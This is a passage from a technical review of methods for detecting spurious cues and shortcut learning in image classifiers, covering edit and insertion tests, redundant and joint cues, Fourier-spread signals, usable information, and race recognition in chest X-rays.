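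Other remedies have drawbacks. According to *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026), filling the gap with realistic content from a second model can introduce new artefacts, while training the model to cope with masks takes substantial resources and requires permission to modify it. Removal is easier in some architectures, such as vision transformers, which process a picture as separate patches. An auditor can leave patches out instead of painting over them. In examples from *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), transformers still classified pictures correctly with patches missing, while ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, misclassified the masked versions.

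A simple safeguard is a placebo edit, which disturbs the picture in the same way but leaves the cue's value unchanged. For a mask over a corner tag, the placebo is a mask of the same size over an empty corner, and for a swap from a water background to a land background, it is a swap from one water background to another. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) first compared suspected cues against generic changes such as flips or crops. That test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebos as cues, but it confirmed none when the comparison used matched placebos.

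### Adding the cue where it doesn't belong

Adding a cue can expose reliance that removing it would miss. *What is Missing?* (2026) recreates the link that Nauta and colleagues found between coloured patches and benign skin lesions. Training a network not to rely on the presence of patches reduced the problem, but the network still misclassified malignant lesions when the researchers inserted patches, because it had learned to treat the absence of a patch as a sign of malignancy. The malignant images had no patches to remove, so only insertion could reveal this.

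Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, used insertion to expose a shortcut in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, probably from the websites of carton factories, but none of the validation pictures of cartons do. When Li and colleagues put a transparent watermark on every validation picture, ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. The watermark did not have to contain the same words as the ones in the training data.

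The fall in overall accuracy probably overstates the shortcut, because a watermark also obscures part of the picture. ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" rose by only about 7.6 points. The rise in accuracy on cartons is better evidence, since obscuring a carton should make it harder to recognise. Accuracy on cartons also rose in models whose overall accuracy hardly changed. One large transformer lost 3.5 points overall and gained 30 on cartons.

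### Editing chest X-rays with RoentMod

Adding an illness to an X-ray is harder than adding a watermark to a photograph. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines an existing generator of chest X-rays with an image-editing model. The user supplies a real X-ray and a short description of a finding, and the tool returns a version of the X-ray with that finding added. This image is a counterfactual, meaning that it shows what the patient's X-ray might have looked like if one thing had been different.

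Cooke and colleagues first checked the edits. They added eight findings separately to each of 100 X-rays with no recorded abnormality. Two radiology readers divided up the 800 edited images and judged about 93% realistic. Six findings appeared in 89% to 99% of the images that were supposed to have them. Cooke and colleagues dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules, which appeared in only 76% and 70%.

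One study ran four existing diagnostic models on normal X-rays and on six edited versions of each, with one finding added per version. A model that recognises each disease by its own signs should raise its estimate for the added finding and leave its other estimates unchanged, except for findings that medically go together. Instead, adding one finding changed the estimates for all the others, which suggests that these models treat any sign of illness as evidence for every illness. For example, adding pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) changed the estimate for hernia. In a model called Ark+, adding a lung mass raised the estimates for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points.

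However, the readers saw an unrequested enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the edited images for most findings, and in 92% of those with added edema. A diagnostic model that raises its estimate for an enlarged heart after an edit may therefore be correct. Cooke and colleagues also warn that the editor may make changes that people can't see, and the model could respond to those.

*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) compares a classifier's predictions on the original X-ray, a counterfactual and a control image, which serves as a placebo. The cue was the view, meaning whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. The researchers trained classifiers at ten strengths of association between the view and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). As the association grew, AUC fell towards chance on the counterfactuals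 but declined more gradually on the originals, so testing only on the originals would have understated the classifiers' reliance on the view.

An edit can also fail to change the cue. Alavi used a text-guided editor to replace backgrounds and an automatic checker to approve the results, but only 14% to 43% of the approved edits changed the type of background. Another editor painted over the object itself, yet the checker still approved 79% to 92% of its edits. A person should look at a sample of the edits before anyone interprets the model's response to them. Some cues may be impossible to edit faithfully. Zheng and Makar (2022), in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, think this is true in most cases.

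Adding RoentMod's images to the training data reduced the shortcuts. AUC for edema rose from 0.766 to 0.901 on held-out X-rays from the hospital that supplied the real training images, and from 0.702 to 0.762 at another hospital. But each edited X-ray had exactly one added finding, and training on these images introduced a weaker shortcut in the opposite direction, so the new model tended to underestimate one finding when another was present.

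### Retraining with the cue stronger or weaker

If a cue is a shortcut, strengthening its link to the label in the training data should increase the model's reliance on it. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers added a small patch to a growing share of the dog pictures in a training set and tested the trained networks on pictures of ships with the same patch. The more dog pictures had the patch, the more often the networks classified patched ships as dogs.

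Weakening the link doesn't require any editing. Zheng and Makar give each training example the weight

$$w = \frac{P(y)\,P(v)}{P(y, v)},$$

where $y$ is the label and $v$ is the cue. In the earlier set of 100 horses and cars, a horse with a tag gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.45, or about 0.56, and a horse without one gets 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05 = 5. After weighting, the tag no longer predicts the label. The drawback is that five untagged horses now count for as much as 45 tagged ones, so the result depends heavily on those five.

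Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, vary how strongly a model encodes a cue instead. They mainly studied age, which is a difficult case because older people really do have a higher risk of many diseases, so a model may be right to use it. Brown and colleagues call the use of age a shortcut if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance. Their method, ShorT, works as follows:

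1. Train a network with two outputs, one for the disease and one for the patient's age, which share the same internal features.
2. Multiply the training signal from the age output by some factor. A positive factor makes the shared features encode age more strongly, and a negative one suppresses it. With 25 factors and five random starts for each, this gives 125 models.
3. Train a probe to predict age from each model's features. A smaller average error means stronger encoding.
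4. Measure how much each model's error rates vary with the patient's age.
5. Check whether encoding and unfairness rise and fall together across the 125 models.

The measure in step 4, separation, comes from two logistic regressions on age, one for the true positive rate and one for the false positive rate. Separation $s$ is the average size of the two slopes, and performance changes by a factor of about $e^{s \Delta a}$ over $\Delta a$ years. A separation of 0.01 therefore means a change of about 10.5% per decade.

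In the age experiments, a negative rank correlation between the probe's error and separation indicates a shortcut:

| Task and training data | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion, original data | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Pleural effusion, stronger link with age | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
| Pleural effusion, link with age removed | 0.116 | 0.218 |
| Acne, original data | −0.177 | 0.075 |

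The method also found that a model for detecting enlarged hearts used race as a shortcut. In that case, some of the fairer models performed as well as the original.

How well a model encoded age would alone have been a poor guide to how much its performance varied with age. Among models whose probes predicted age with similar error (8.5 to 9.5 years), performance varied by an average of 1.6% per decade of age after training on the balanced data and 47% after training on the data with the stronger link.

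Acne was an especially useful test because subgroup accuracy and a probe would both have pointed to a shortcut. The acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the model encoded age strongly, and its accuracy varied greatly with age. Brown and colleagues conclude that shortcut learning does not appear to cause this variation, and suggest that acne may look different in older patients or that the labels may vary in quality. This conclusion seems a little too firm. The correlation for acne is close to the one they accept as evidence of a shortcut for effusion, although the p-values fall on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold. ShorT indicates whether a shortcut is statistically present, not how strong it is, and Brown and colleagues caution that it can mislead when subgroups are small or when the training factor does not vary the encoding widely.

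### When removing one cue exposes another

Most of these tests examine one cue at a time, but a model can rely on several. Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, a dataset in which a network has to tell city cars from country cars. In the training pictures, the background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car 95% of the time. A standard network was 97.6% accurate on pictures with the same mix. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background was misleading, 11.2 points when only the object was, and 69.2 points when both were.

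They then applied four methods that reduce reliance on a cue by using labels for it. Whenever a method had labels for only one of the two cues, the gap for the other grew. In the worst case, removing the influence of the object widened the background gap from 15.4 to 60.2 points.

A wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that the model relies more on the remaining cue. Alavi shows this with a linear model in which each cue adds to or subtracts from the score for the correct class. Suppose a bird's own appearance contributes 2, the background 2.5 and a watermark 1. If only the background is misleading, the total is 2 − 2.5 + 1 = 0.5, and the model is right. Training the model to ignore the watermark lowers the total to −0.5, so the model is wrong. Its weight on the background hasn't changed, but the watermark no longer happens to offset the misleading background. When both cues are misleading,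 the same training raises the total from −1.5 to −0.5.

The same pattern appeared in a version of Waterbirds with watermarks. Training a network to ignore the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4% but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Li and colleagues' results also fit this account, since the gap for pictures where both cues were misleading shrank in all eight of their runs with labels for one cue. An auditor who checks only worst-group accuracy after a repair could therefore miss a group that the repair has harmed, and checking only a single cue could lead them to mistake a partial improvement for a failure.

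In the UrbanCars experiment, one method that used labels for both cues reduced every gap to 2.2 points or less, but lowered accuracy on the ordinary mix from 97.6% to 89.0%. It could do this only because Li and colleagues had added both cues themselves and knew what to label.

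## Why tests of named cues can miss the feature that matters

Unlike Li and colleagues, an auditor of real data has only a list of suspected cues. The auditor can test each one correctly, rule them all out, and still have a model that relies on a spurious feature. This can happen when cues predict the label only in combination, when the model has another copy of a cue, or when a cue is spread so thinly over the input that no single part of it matters.

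### Cues that work only together

Suppose two clinics send equal numbers of skin photographs, and half the lesions at each are malignant. One clinic lays a ruler beside every malignant lesion, and the other lays one beside every benign lesion. Let $A$ stand for the clinic, $B$ for the ruler and $Y$ for the diagnosis. Each row of this table covers a quarter of the pictures:

| Clinic $A$ | Ruler $B$ | Malignant $Y$ |
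|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The label $Y$ is the XOR of two bits, the clinic $A$ and the presence of a ruler $B$. Half the pictures with a ruler are malignant, and so are half of those without one, so $I(B;Y) = 0$. The same holds for the clinic. But together the two bits determine the label, so $I(A,B;Y) = H(Y) = 1$ bit. An audit that scores one attribute at a time would give both a utility of zero. Comparing accuracy across subgroups would not reveal the dependence either, because a model that computes the XOR is always right at both clinics, with or without a ruler.

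Ablation works better. If the auditor replaces $B$ with its value from a random picture, $B$ changes half the time. Each change reverses the XOR, so half the model's decisions change and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. But the auditor has to count the changed decisions, because the share of pictures that the model calls malignant stays the same. Half the changes go from malignant to benign and half go the other way. For the same reason, adding a ruler to every picture would not push the model towards either diagnosis on average.

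Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, give a version of XOR with measurements instead of bits. Two variables that are useless separately divide the classes cleanly when used together. XOR also extends to more than two bits. If the label is 1 whenever an odd number of $n$ bits are 1, then any $n - 1$ of them reveal nothing about the label, because it still depends on the missing bit. Scoring all pairs of attributes would therefore miss such a cue made of three attributes, and 100 recorded attributes form 161,700 triples, compared with 4,950 pairs.

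Joint cues are also hard to remove. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, consider four short reviews, of which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model could get all four right by memorising the pairs, but it would misclassify "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs too would prevent this, but it would also remove the information needed to learn what "not" does. Balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text would leave nothing to learn. An auditor therefore has to judge which combinations belong to the task.

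### Cues with a spare copy

Now suppose that $A$ and $B$ each match the label perfectly, and the model answers "yes" if either is present. The table compares this OR rule with an AND rule, which requires both:

| Edit | OR rule | AND rule |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one cue from an input that has both | No change | Answer changes |
| Remove both cues | Answer changes | Answer changes |
| Add one cue to an input that has neither | Answer changes | No change |

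Under the OR rule, an auditor who removes $A$, restores it and then removes $B$ sees no change in the decision either time. Recording scores as well as decisions helps if the model sums the two cues, since the score falls from 2 to 1, but not if it takes the larger of the two, since the score stays at 1. Adding one cue to an input that has neither reveals the OR rule but not the AND rule, so an auditor needs to test both removing and adding cues.

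*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes the same asymmetry for components inside a network. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a simplified network, that the effect of inserting a component's signal and the effect of deleting the component depend on different quantities. Without further assumptions, neither effect bounds the other.

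Real networks also contain spare copies. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads, which are components that move information between words, are mainly responsible for producing "Mary". The margin between the scores for the right and wrong names was 2.57, and removing all three heads changed it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

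Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant component can give identical results in every measurement made on the components one by one in the intact model. They therefore remove the main components and, with those still removed, measure how much more each remaining component matters. In the OR example, removing $B$ has no effect while $A$ is present but changes the answer once $A$ is gone, whereas removing an irrelevant cue has no effect in either case. Ranking GPT-2's heads this way separated the known backups from the other heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score from the intact model. The method depends on removing the right components first, because the AUC fell to about 0.40 when they started with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage.

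Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that "backup" components are already active before the component they seem to replace is removed. They reduced the main signal in steps in four language models and measured how other parts of the network responded. In 68 of 81 cases, the other part's contribution changed roughly linearly, with no sudden switch. Most of these parts had been working against the main signal from the start. If a component adds 3 to a score and another part subtracts 1 in response, removing the component lowers the score by only 2. Ablation then understates the component's direct contribution even though nothing has taken over its role.

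The worst case for an audit is a redundant cue that nobody has named. Suppose $A$ is a source tag and $B$ is a faint stripe from the camera. Removing the tag doesn't change the model's predictions, because the model can still use the stripe, so the auditor rules out the tag and never suspects the stripe. Pasting the tag onto pictures that have neither cue would show that the model can use the tag, but no test of the tag would identify the stripe. A useful warning sign is that the model still predicts the label after the auditor has removed the named cues and the object itself.

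Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*, apply a framework that covers both duplicate and joint cues. It splits the information that two features have about a label into four parts:

$$I(Y;A,B) = \text{Uni}(Y{:}A|B) + \text{Uni}(Y{:}B|A) + \text{Red}(Y{:}A,B) + \text{Syn}(Y{:}A,B).$$

Each unique part is available from only one of the features, the redundant part is available from either, and the synergistic part requires both. If the target is the XOR of two independent fair bits, those bits carry one bit of synergy about it. If both features copy a target that is one fair bit, they carry one bit of redundancy. All three kinds can occur together. Let the target be three fair bits $Z_1, Z_2, Z_3$, and let $N$ be another fair bit, all independent. If $A$ contains $Z_1$, $Z_2$ and the XOR of $Z_3$ with $N$,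 while $B$ contains $Z_2$ and $N$, then $Z_1$ is unique to $A$, $Z_2$ is redundant, and $Z_3$ is synergistic because recovering it requires both $A$ and $B$.

Halder and colleagues propose measuring a dataset's spuriousness by the spurious feature's unique information, which is the information it gives about the label that the core features do not. In Waterbirds, the background's unique information was much larger than any information in the bird. However, a low value does not show that a network will ignore the feature. In Shah and colleagues' pairs of digits and photographs, either half was enough to determine the label, so the digit had no unique information, yet the networks relied on it.

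### Cues spread over the whole input

The camera's stripe raises a different problem. Take a grey picture of 64 by 64 pixels, 4,096 in all, with a faint wave of height $a$ that repeats $k = 8$ times across the width. In column $n$, the wave adds $a\cos(2\pi kn/64)$ to every pixel. Let a linear model multiply each pixel by the weight $\cos(2\pi kn/64)$ and add up the results. The wave then contributes

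$$64 \sum_{n=0}^{63} a\cos^2(2\pi kn/64) = 64 \times 32a = 2048a$$

to the score, since $\cos^2$ averages one half. Setting one pixel to zero removes $a\cos^2(2\pi kn/64)$ of this, which averages $a/2$, or 1/4096 of the total. Deleting frequency $k$ removes all of it. Deleting any other frequency $j$ removes none of it, because the products $\cos(2\pi kn/64)\cos(2\pi jn/64)$ add up to zero over the row. (In the Fourier transform of a picture, each wave appears as two mirror-image coefficients, and the auditor has to delete both.)

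Such a cue can be very weak in each pixel and still be reliable. Suppose the wave is one grey level high, appears in only one of two equally common classes, and lies under independent noise with a standard deviation of 10 levels. A guess based on the best single pixel would be right only 52% of the time. In the weighted sum, the wave contributes 2,048, while the noise has a standard deviation of $10\sqrt{2048}$, or about 453. With a threshold halfway between the classes, the model is right 98.8% of the time. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are not independent, so the figures would differ.

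Most edits to the pixels would not reveal this cue. Deleting a single pixel removes about half a unit of the wave's contribution to the score, but the noise in that pixel typically changes the score by about 7 units. Covering a quarter of the picture removes roughly a quarter of the wave's contribution and leaves about 1,536, well above the threshold of 1,024. The auditor would have to cover about half the picture to change a typical decision.

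An auditor who worked only in the spectrum, one frequency at a time, could also miss a small source tag, because no single representation makes every cue compact. A single bright pixel, for example, has equal strength at every frequency, so deleting one of its 4,096 Fourier coefficients removes only 1/4096 of it.

Guyon and Elisseeff give an example with two variables. The classes are centred on (−1, −1) and (1, 1), each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, so their centres are 2 apart on either axis. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes one of them run through both centres, which are $2\sqrt{2}$ apart along it. The spread is the same, so someone who looks along one axis at a time can now separate the classes better, even though the data haven't changed. Apart from scaling, the Fourier transform is a similar change of axes in 4,096 dimensions.

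### Information that an observer can use

These examples seem to conflict with a basic theorem. The data processing inequality states that for any function $t$,

$$I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y),$$

so no processing of the input $X$ can increase its mutual information with the label $Y$. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, explain that mutual information depends only on the probabilities of the values, not on the values themselves. Renaming every value leaves it unchanged, and merging two values can only lower it. *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026) compares processing data that has no bearing on a question to torturing an uninformed witness.

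If $t$ is invertible, the inequality applies in both directions. Since $X = t^{-1}(t(X))$, the original is a processed version of the transformed input, so $I(X;Y) \le I(t(X);Y)$ as well, and the two are equal. A full Fourier transform is invertible, so it does not change the input's mutual information with $Y$.

Shannon's measure assumes an observer with unlimited ability to compute. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace this assumption with a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of models that a given observer can use. Each model $f$ turns an input $x$ into a probability distribution over labels, $f[x]$, and also has a prediction for when it receives no input, $f[\varnothing]$. The uncertainty that remains is the average loss of the best model in the family:

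$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{f[x](y)}\right], \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) = \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{f[\varnothing](y)}\right].$$

Predictive $\mathcal{V}$-information is the reduction in loss that the input makes possible:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

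The definition has one technical condition, called optional ignorance. If a model in the family can output a distribution for some input, the family must also contain a model that outputs that distribution for every input. This ensures that an input never makes the observer worse off, so $I_{\mathcal{V}}$ is never negative. If the family contains every possible function, $I_{\mathcal{V}}$ is ordinary mutual information. With linear regression and a fixed spread, it is the variance of $Y$ multiplied by $R^2$, the share of variance explained.

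The two clinics show how an invertible transformation can help. Replace the pair $(A, B)$ with $(A, A \oplus B)$, where $\oplus$ means XOR. Applying the same operation again recovers $B$, so the step loses nothing. The information about the label is:

| Observer | From $(A, B)$ | From $(A, A \oplus B)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Any function | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Logistic regression | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| One bit at a time | 0 bits | 1 bit |

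Logistic regression predicts from a weighted sum of its inputs. Given the original pair, it can do no better than predicting 50% every time, because any weight on $A$ or $B$ improves its predictions for some pictures and worsens them at least as much for others. After the transformation, the second bit equals the label, so logistic regression can predict the label from that bit alone.

Encryption is the standard example. With a scheme such as RSA, a message and its encrypted version have the same mutual information with any label, because someone with unlimited computing power can convert one into the other. Xu and colleagues point out that a practical language model can learn a lot from the message and almost nothing from the encrypted version. If $X$ is the encrypted message and $t$ is decryption, $I_{\mathcal{V}}(t(X) \to Y)$ is large while $I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y)$ is close to zero.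 Encryption also limits what any search for hidden cues could rule out.

Computation can hide information from a limited observer as well as reveal it, so a cue may be easy to create but hard to read. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on rule 30, which repeatedly updates a row of black and white cells according to the colours of each cell and its two neighbours. The transformers could predict the row after eight updates as well as theory allows, but they did persistently worse at recovering the starting row from the updated one.

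Another limit is the amount of data. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, consider two classes whose examples scatter evenly around different centres in $d$ dimensions. The classifier estimates each centre from $N$ training examples and assigns a new example to the nearer one. With unlimited data, it becomes the best possible classifier, which no processing can improve. For every finite $N$, however, they prove that some processing lowers its approximate error, which for classes of equal size is

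$$Q\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{S}}{\sqrt{\left(\frac{d}{2S} + 1\right)\frac{1}{N} + \frac{d}{4SN^2} + 1}}\right).$$

Here $S$ measures how far apart the classes are relative to the noise, and $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. The processing keeps the direction that separates the classes and drops other dimensions, which reduces $d$ without changing $S$.

For the faint wave above, $S = 5.12$. With 50 training pictures per class, the formula gives an error of about 23% on the 4,096 raw pixels. If the auditor keeps only 64 Fourier components, including the one for the wave, the error falls to about 2%. A network trained on many thousands of pictures could therefore learn a cue that an auditor with a hundred pictures would miss in the raw pixels but find in the Fourier spectrum.

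Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, measured a gap between the information that people and machines can use in real data. They analysed product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace, and asked how much usable information the text held about whether an AI model would select the product. After the release of ChatGPT, the amount usable by a language model rose by 0.143 bits, more than 40% of the largest possible increase. A study with human participants found little or no change in the amount people could use.

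In an audit, the choice of $\mathcal{V}$ matters as much as the transformation. If the family is much weaker than the audited network, a result near zero shows only that the weak family could not use the cue. A very rich family can fit accidents in a small sample, and the error bound that Xu and colleagues derive grows with the family's complexity. A sensible choice is a family similar to the network under audit, scored on examples it was not trained on. (A pointwise version of the measure, which scores single examples, is useful for text.)

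### Three meanings of "visible only after a transformation"

An auditor may find a cue in an image's spectrum that nobody could see in its pixels. The network may already use this cue, it may be able to use it in the future, or the transformation may have created it.

**The network already computes the transformation.** In this case, the network uses the cue and only the auditor has missed it. The linear model above is an example, since its weights form a wave and so measure the strength of one frequency directly from the pixels. A network with one hidden layer can also compute XOR without being given $A \oplus B$ as an input. Removing every cue that people can see in the pixels would leave the shortcut in place.

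To confirm this, the auditor can transform a picture, delete the suspected wave, convert the result back to pixels and run the original network on it. Deleting another wave of similar strength serves as a control. Training a new classifier on the spectra would show only that the cue can be decoded from them, not whether the original network uses it. The edit is straightforward for an invertible transformation like the Fourier transform. It is harder for a brightness histogram, which discards the positions of the pixels. Many pictures match an edited histogram, and the auditor has to choose one that doesn't disturb other cues.

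**The network doesn't use the cue now but could later.** Suppose the stripes start at a random position in each picture. A fixed weighted sum of the pixels is then positive for some striped pictures and negative for others, averaging zero, so a linear model can't use the stripes. But the strength of the wave in the spectrum doesn't depend on where the stripes start. If someone changed the preprocessing to supply these strengths, the same kind of model could start to rely on them.

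Fine-tuning (further training on new data) could have a similar effect, even after earlier repairs. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, training methods meant to reduce reliance on lexical overlap (the words two sentences share) left the overlap at least as easy to extract from the model's internal representation. If overlap predicted the label again in later training data, the model would not have to learn to detect it from scratch.

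An edit test would correctly show that the current network does not rely on the cue. The auditor should still record the cue as a risk, limit the verdict to this network with this preprocessing, and repeat the test if either changes. Removing the cue from the data before retraining may take less work than checking for it each time.

The data processing inequality implies that a fixed function applied in the same way to every input can't add information about the label. If a transformation seems to have created a cue, it may have treated the classes differently, for example because a new version of the software processed only the malignant cases. The inequality doesn't apply in that case because the output depends on the label as well as on the input.

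Another possibility is that the step made existing information usable, as the padding around the aeroplanes in Pascal VOC probably did. If the software worked out the padding from each picture alone, the padding added no information, but it turned the picture's proportions and the colour of the sky into a plain border that the network could recognise.

A search can also turn up a cue that predicts the label only by chance, because the inequality concerns true probabilities and an auditor has only a sample. If someone tried 1,000 transformations unrelated to the label on 100 test pictures from two equally common classes, the best one would probably predict the label about 66% of the time. Testing it on new pictures would expose the mistake.

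Finally, an edit can provoke a response that the network never shows on ordinary inputs. Ahmad and colleagues point out that setting a component to zero or to its average changes its signal by an amount that varies between inputs, and can push the signal outside its natural range. They instead move the component's values in steps towards those it takes on a matched input with the opposite label. An auditor can do the same with a wave by gradually lowering its strength to a level found in pictures of the other class.

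If the deployed system includes the step that created the cue, the network can rely on the cue in ordinary use, and the step needs to be fixed. If only the auditor performed the step, the cue is not evidence of a shortcut in the deployed network.

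## Two medical cases in which removing the suspected cues was not enough

Neural networks can recognise a patient's race from a chest X-ray, and they can recognise which hospital prepared a tissue slide. In both cases, researchers tested or removed the cues they suspected, and the networks still succeeded. A network trained to diagnose disease could use race or hospital as a shortcut.

### Race from chest X-rays

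Radiologists generally believe they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to do this, using patients' self-reported race as the label. The networks' AUC on X-rays ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, including on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data. Networks also predicted race from chest CT scans (AUC 0.87 to 0.96) and mammograms (AUC 0.81).

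Gichoya and colleagues then tested possible explanations. If networks recognise race through body build, for example, a measure of build should predict race well by itself.

| Information given to the model | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |
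| Chest X-ray with the brightest areas, such as bone, clipped | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Ordinary chest X-ray | 0.94 to 0.99 |

The networks also did well among patients of similar body-mass index (0.92 to 0.99) and among those with no recorded disease (0.91 to 0.95). But a network trained on data in which disease was equally distributed scored only 0.75. This could mean that disease contributes something, or that balancing the data left fewer X-rays to learn from.

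These tests rule out less than they seem to. An AUC of 0.55 means that body-mass index predicts race only slightly better than chance, but an X-ray also shows where the fat and muscle are, which could be more predictive. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that some bone may have remained after the clipping, and that several features together could be partly responsible.

They also looked for the part of the image that the model used to predict race. Hiding the regions that saliency maps (a kind of attribution map) marked as important lowered the AUC, but it stayed at 0.67 or more. They then divided X-rays into a grid of nine squares. Removing any one square made little difference, and in most cases a single square predicted race almost as well as the whole image. This resembles the OR rule, with up to nine copies of the cue instead of two.

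Filtering gave a similar result. With a high-pass filter, performance held up even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. With a low-pass filter, performance dropped substantially only when the picture was extremely blurred. Predictions were better than chance even from X-rays reduced to four by four pixels. Because Gichoya and colleagues trained networks on the filtered pictures, the results show that race can be decoded from either high or low frequencies, but not which frequencies a network uses when it has the whole picture.

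### Grey levels, camera settings and cropping

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, changed the images more drastically by reducing each of 298,827 X-rays to a brightness histogram, the percentage of its pixels at each grey level from 1 to 255. A model that combines many small decision trees could still distinguish Black patients from all others with an AUC of 0.772. Gichoya and colleagues had found no usable signal in the average brightness of different tissues (AUC 0.50), but averaging may have hidden differences that the full histogram preserves.

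However, the AUC of 0.772 probably overstates how much the histogram reveals about the patients. The best tree-based models scored only 0.58 to 0.73 within single datasets, and 0.658 on all the data except MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from a Boston hospital. Adding MIMIC-CXR raised the score to 0.772. Black patients account for about 18% of the X-rays in MIMIC-CXR and about 40% of the rest, so a model that recognised only whether an X-ray came from MIMIC-CXR could reach an AUC of about 0.63. A model might well be able to recognise this from the histogram, because Burns and colleagues converted the other hospitals' files to 256 grey levels themselves, to match the format MIMIC-CXR already used.

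Some of the signal remains when the equipment is the same. A small network scored 0.67 from the histograms of 5,718 X-rays of male inpatients aged 60 to 80, all taken on one scanner model at similar settings. Networks that received full images from the same scanner model scored 0.99, so grey levels are at most part of the explanation. Burns and colleagues caution that a histogram still contains traces of body build.

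Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that in two widely used datasets, the technical settings hospitals used to take and process the images influenced the predictions of networks trained to recognise race, partly because of biases in the datasets. This casts doubt on Gichoya and colleagues' presumption that the hospitals behind two of their datasets imaged patients in the same way regardless of race. One such setting is the view, which usually depends on whether the patient can stand or is in bed. If patients of one race more often have X-rays taken in bed, the view becomes a cue for race.

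Lotter then adjusted diagnostic models without using information about race, which reduced their underdiagnosis bias, the tendency to miss disease more often in some groups than in others. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) describes the adjustment as choosing a separate decision threshold for each view. The adjustment did not remove the information about race from the images, so reducing the bias did not require finding every cue for race.

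Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, tried to remove the information instead. They trained networks to diagnose disease from MIMIC-CXR after preparing the X-rays in one of four ways, then trained a probe to predict race from each network's internal features. The preparation methods included masking, which blacked out everything beyond a margin around the lungs; cropping, which kept a rectangle containing the lungs; and CLAHE, a standard contrast-enhancement method that adjusted the brightness histogram separately in small tiles. They tested on MIMIC-CXR (internal) and on CheXpert, a dataset from a California hospital (external).

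| Preparation | Race AUC, internal | Race AUC, external | Diagnostic AUC, internal | Diagnostic AUC, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| CLAHE | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping because it lowered the external race AUC with almost no loss in diagnostic performance. But cropping did not lower the race AUC at the original hospital, and the lower external AUC could also mean that the probe transferred less well.

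The differences in diagnostic AUC between racial groups did not rise and fall with the race AUC either. On the external data, the average difference was 0.078 with no preparation and 0.079 with masking, which had lowered the race AUC the most. It was 0.068 with cropping and 0.071 with CLAHE, which had left race just as decodable.

Cropping may help more when the cue lies outside the organ of interest. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that networks recognised race in heart MRI scans mainly from areas such as the fat under the skin and image artefacts. Their accuracy at recognising race stayed high when the researchers removed the heart from the images, and fell when they cropped the images tightly around it.

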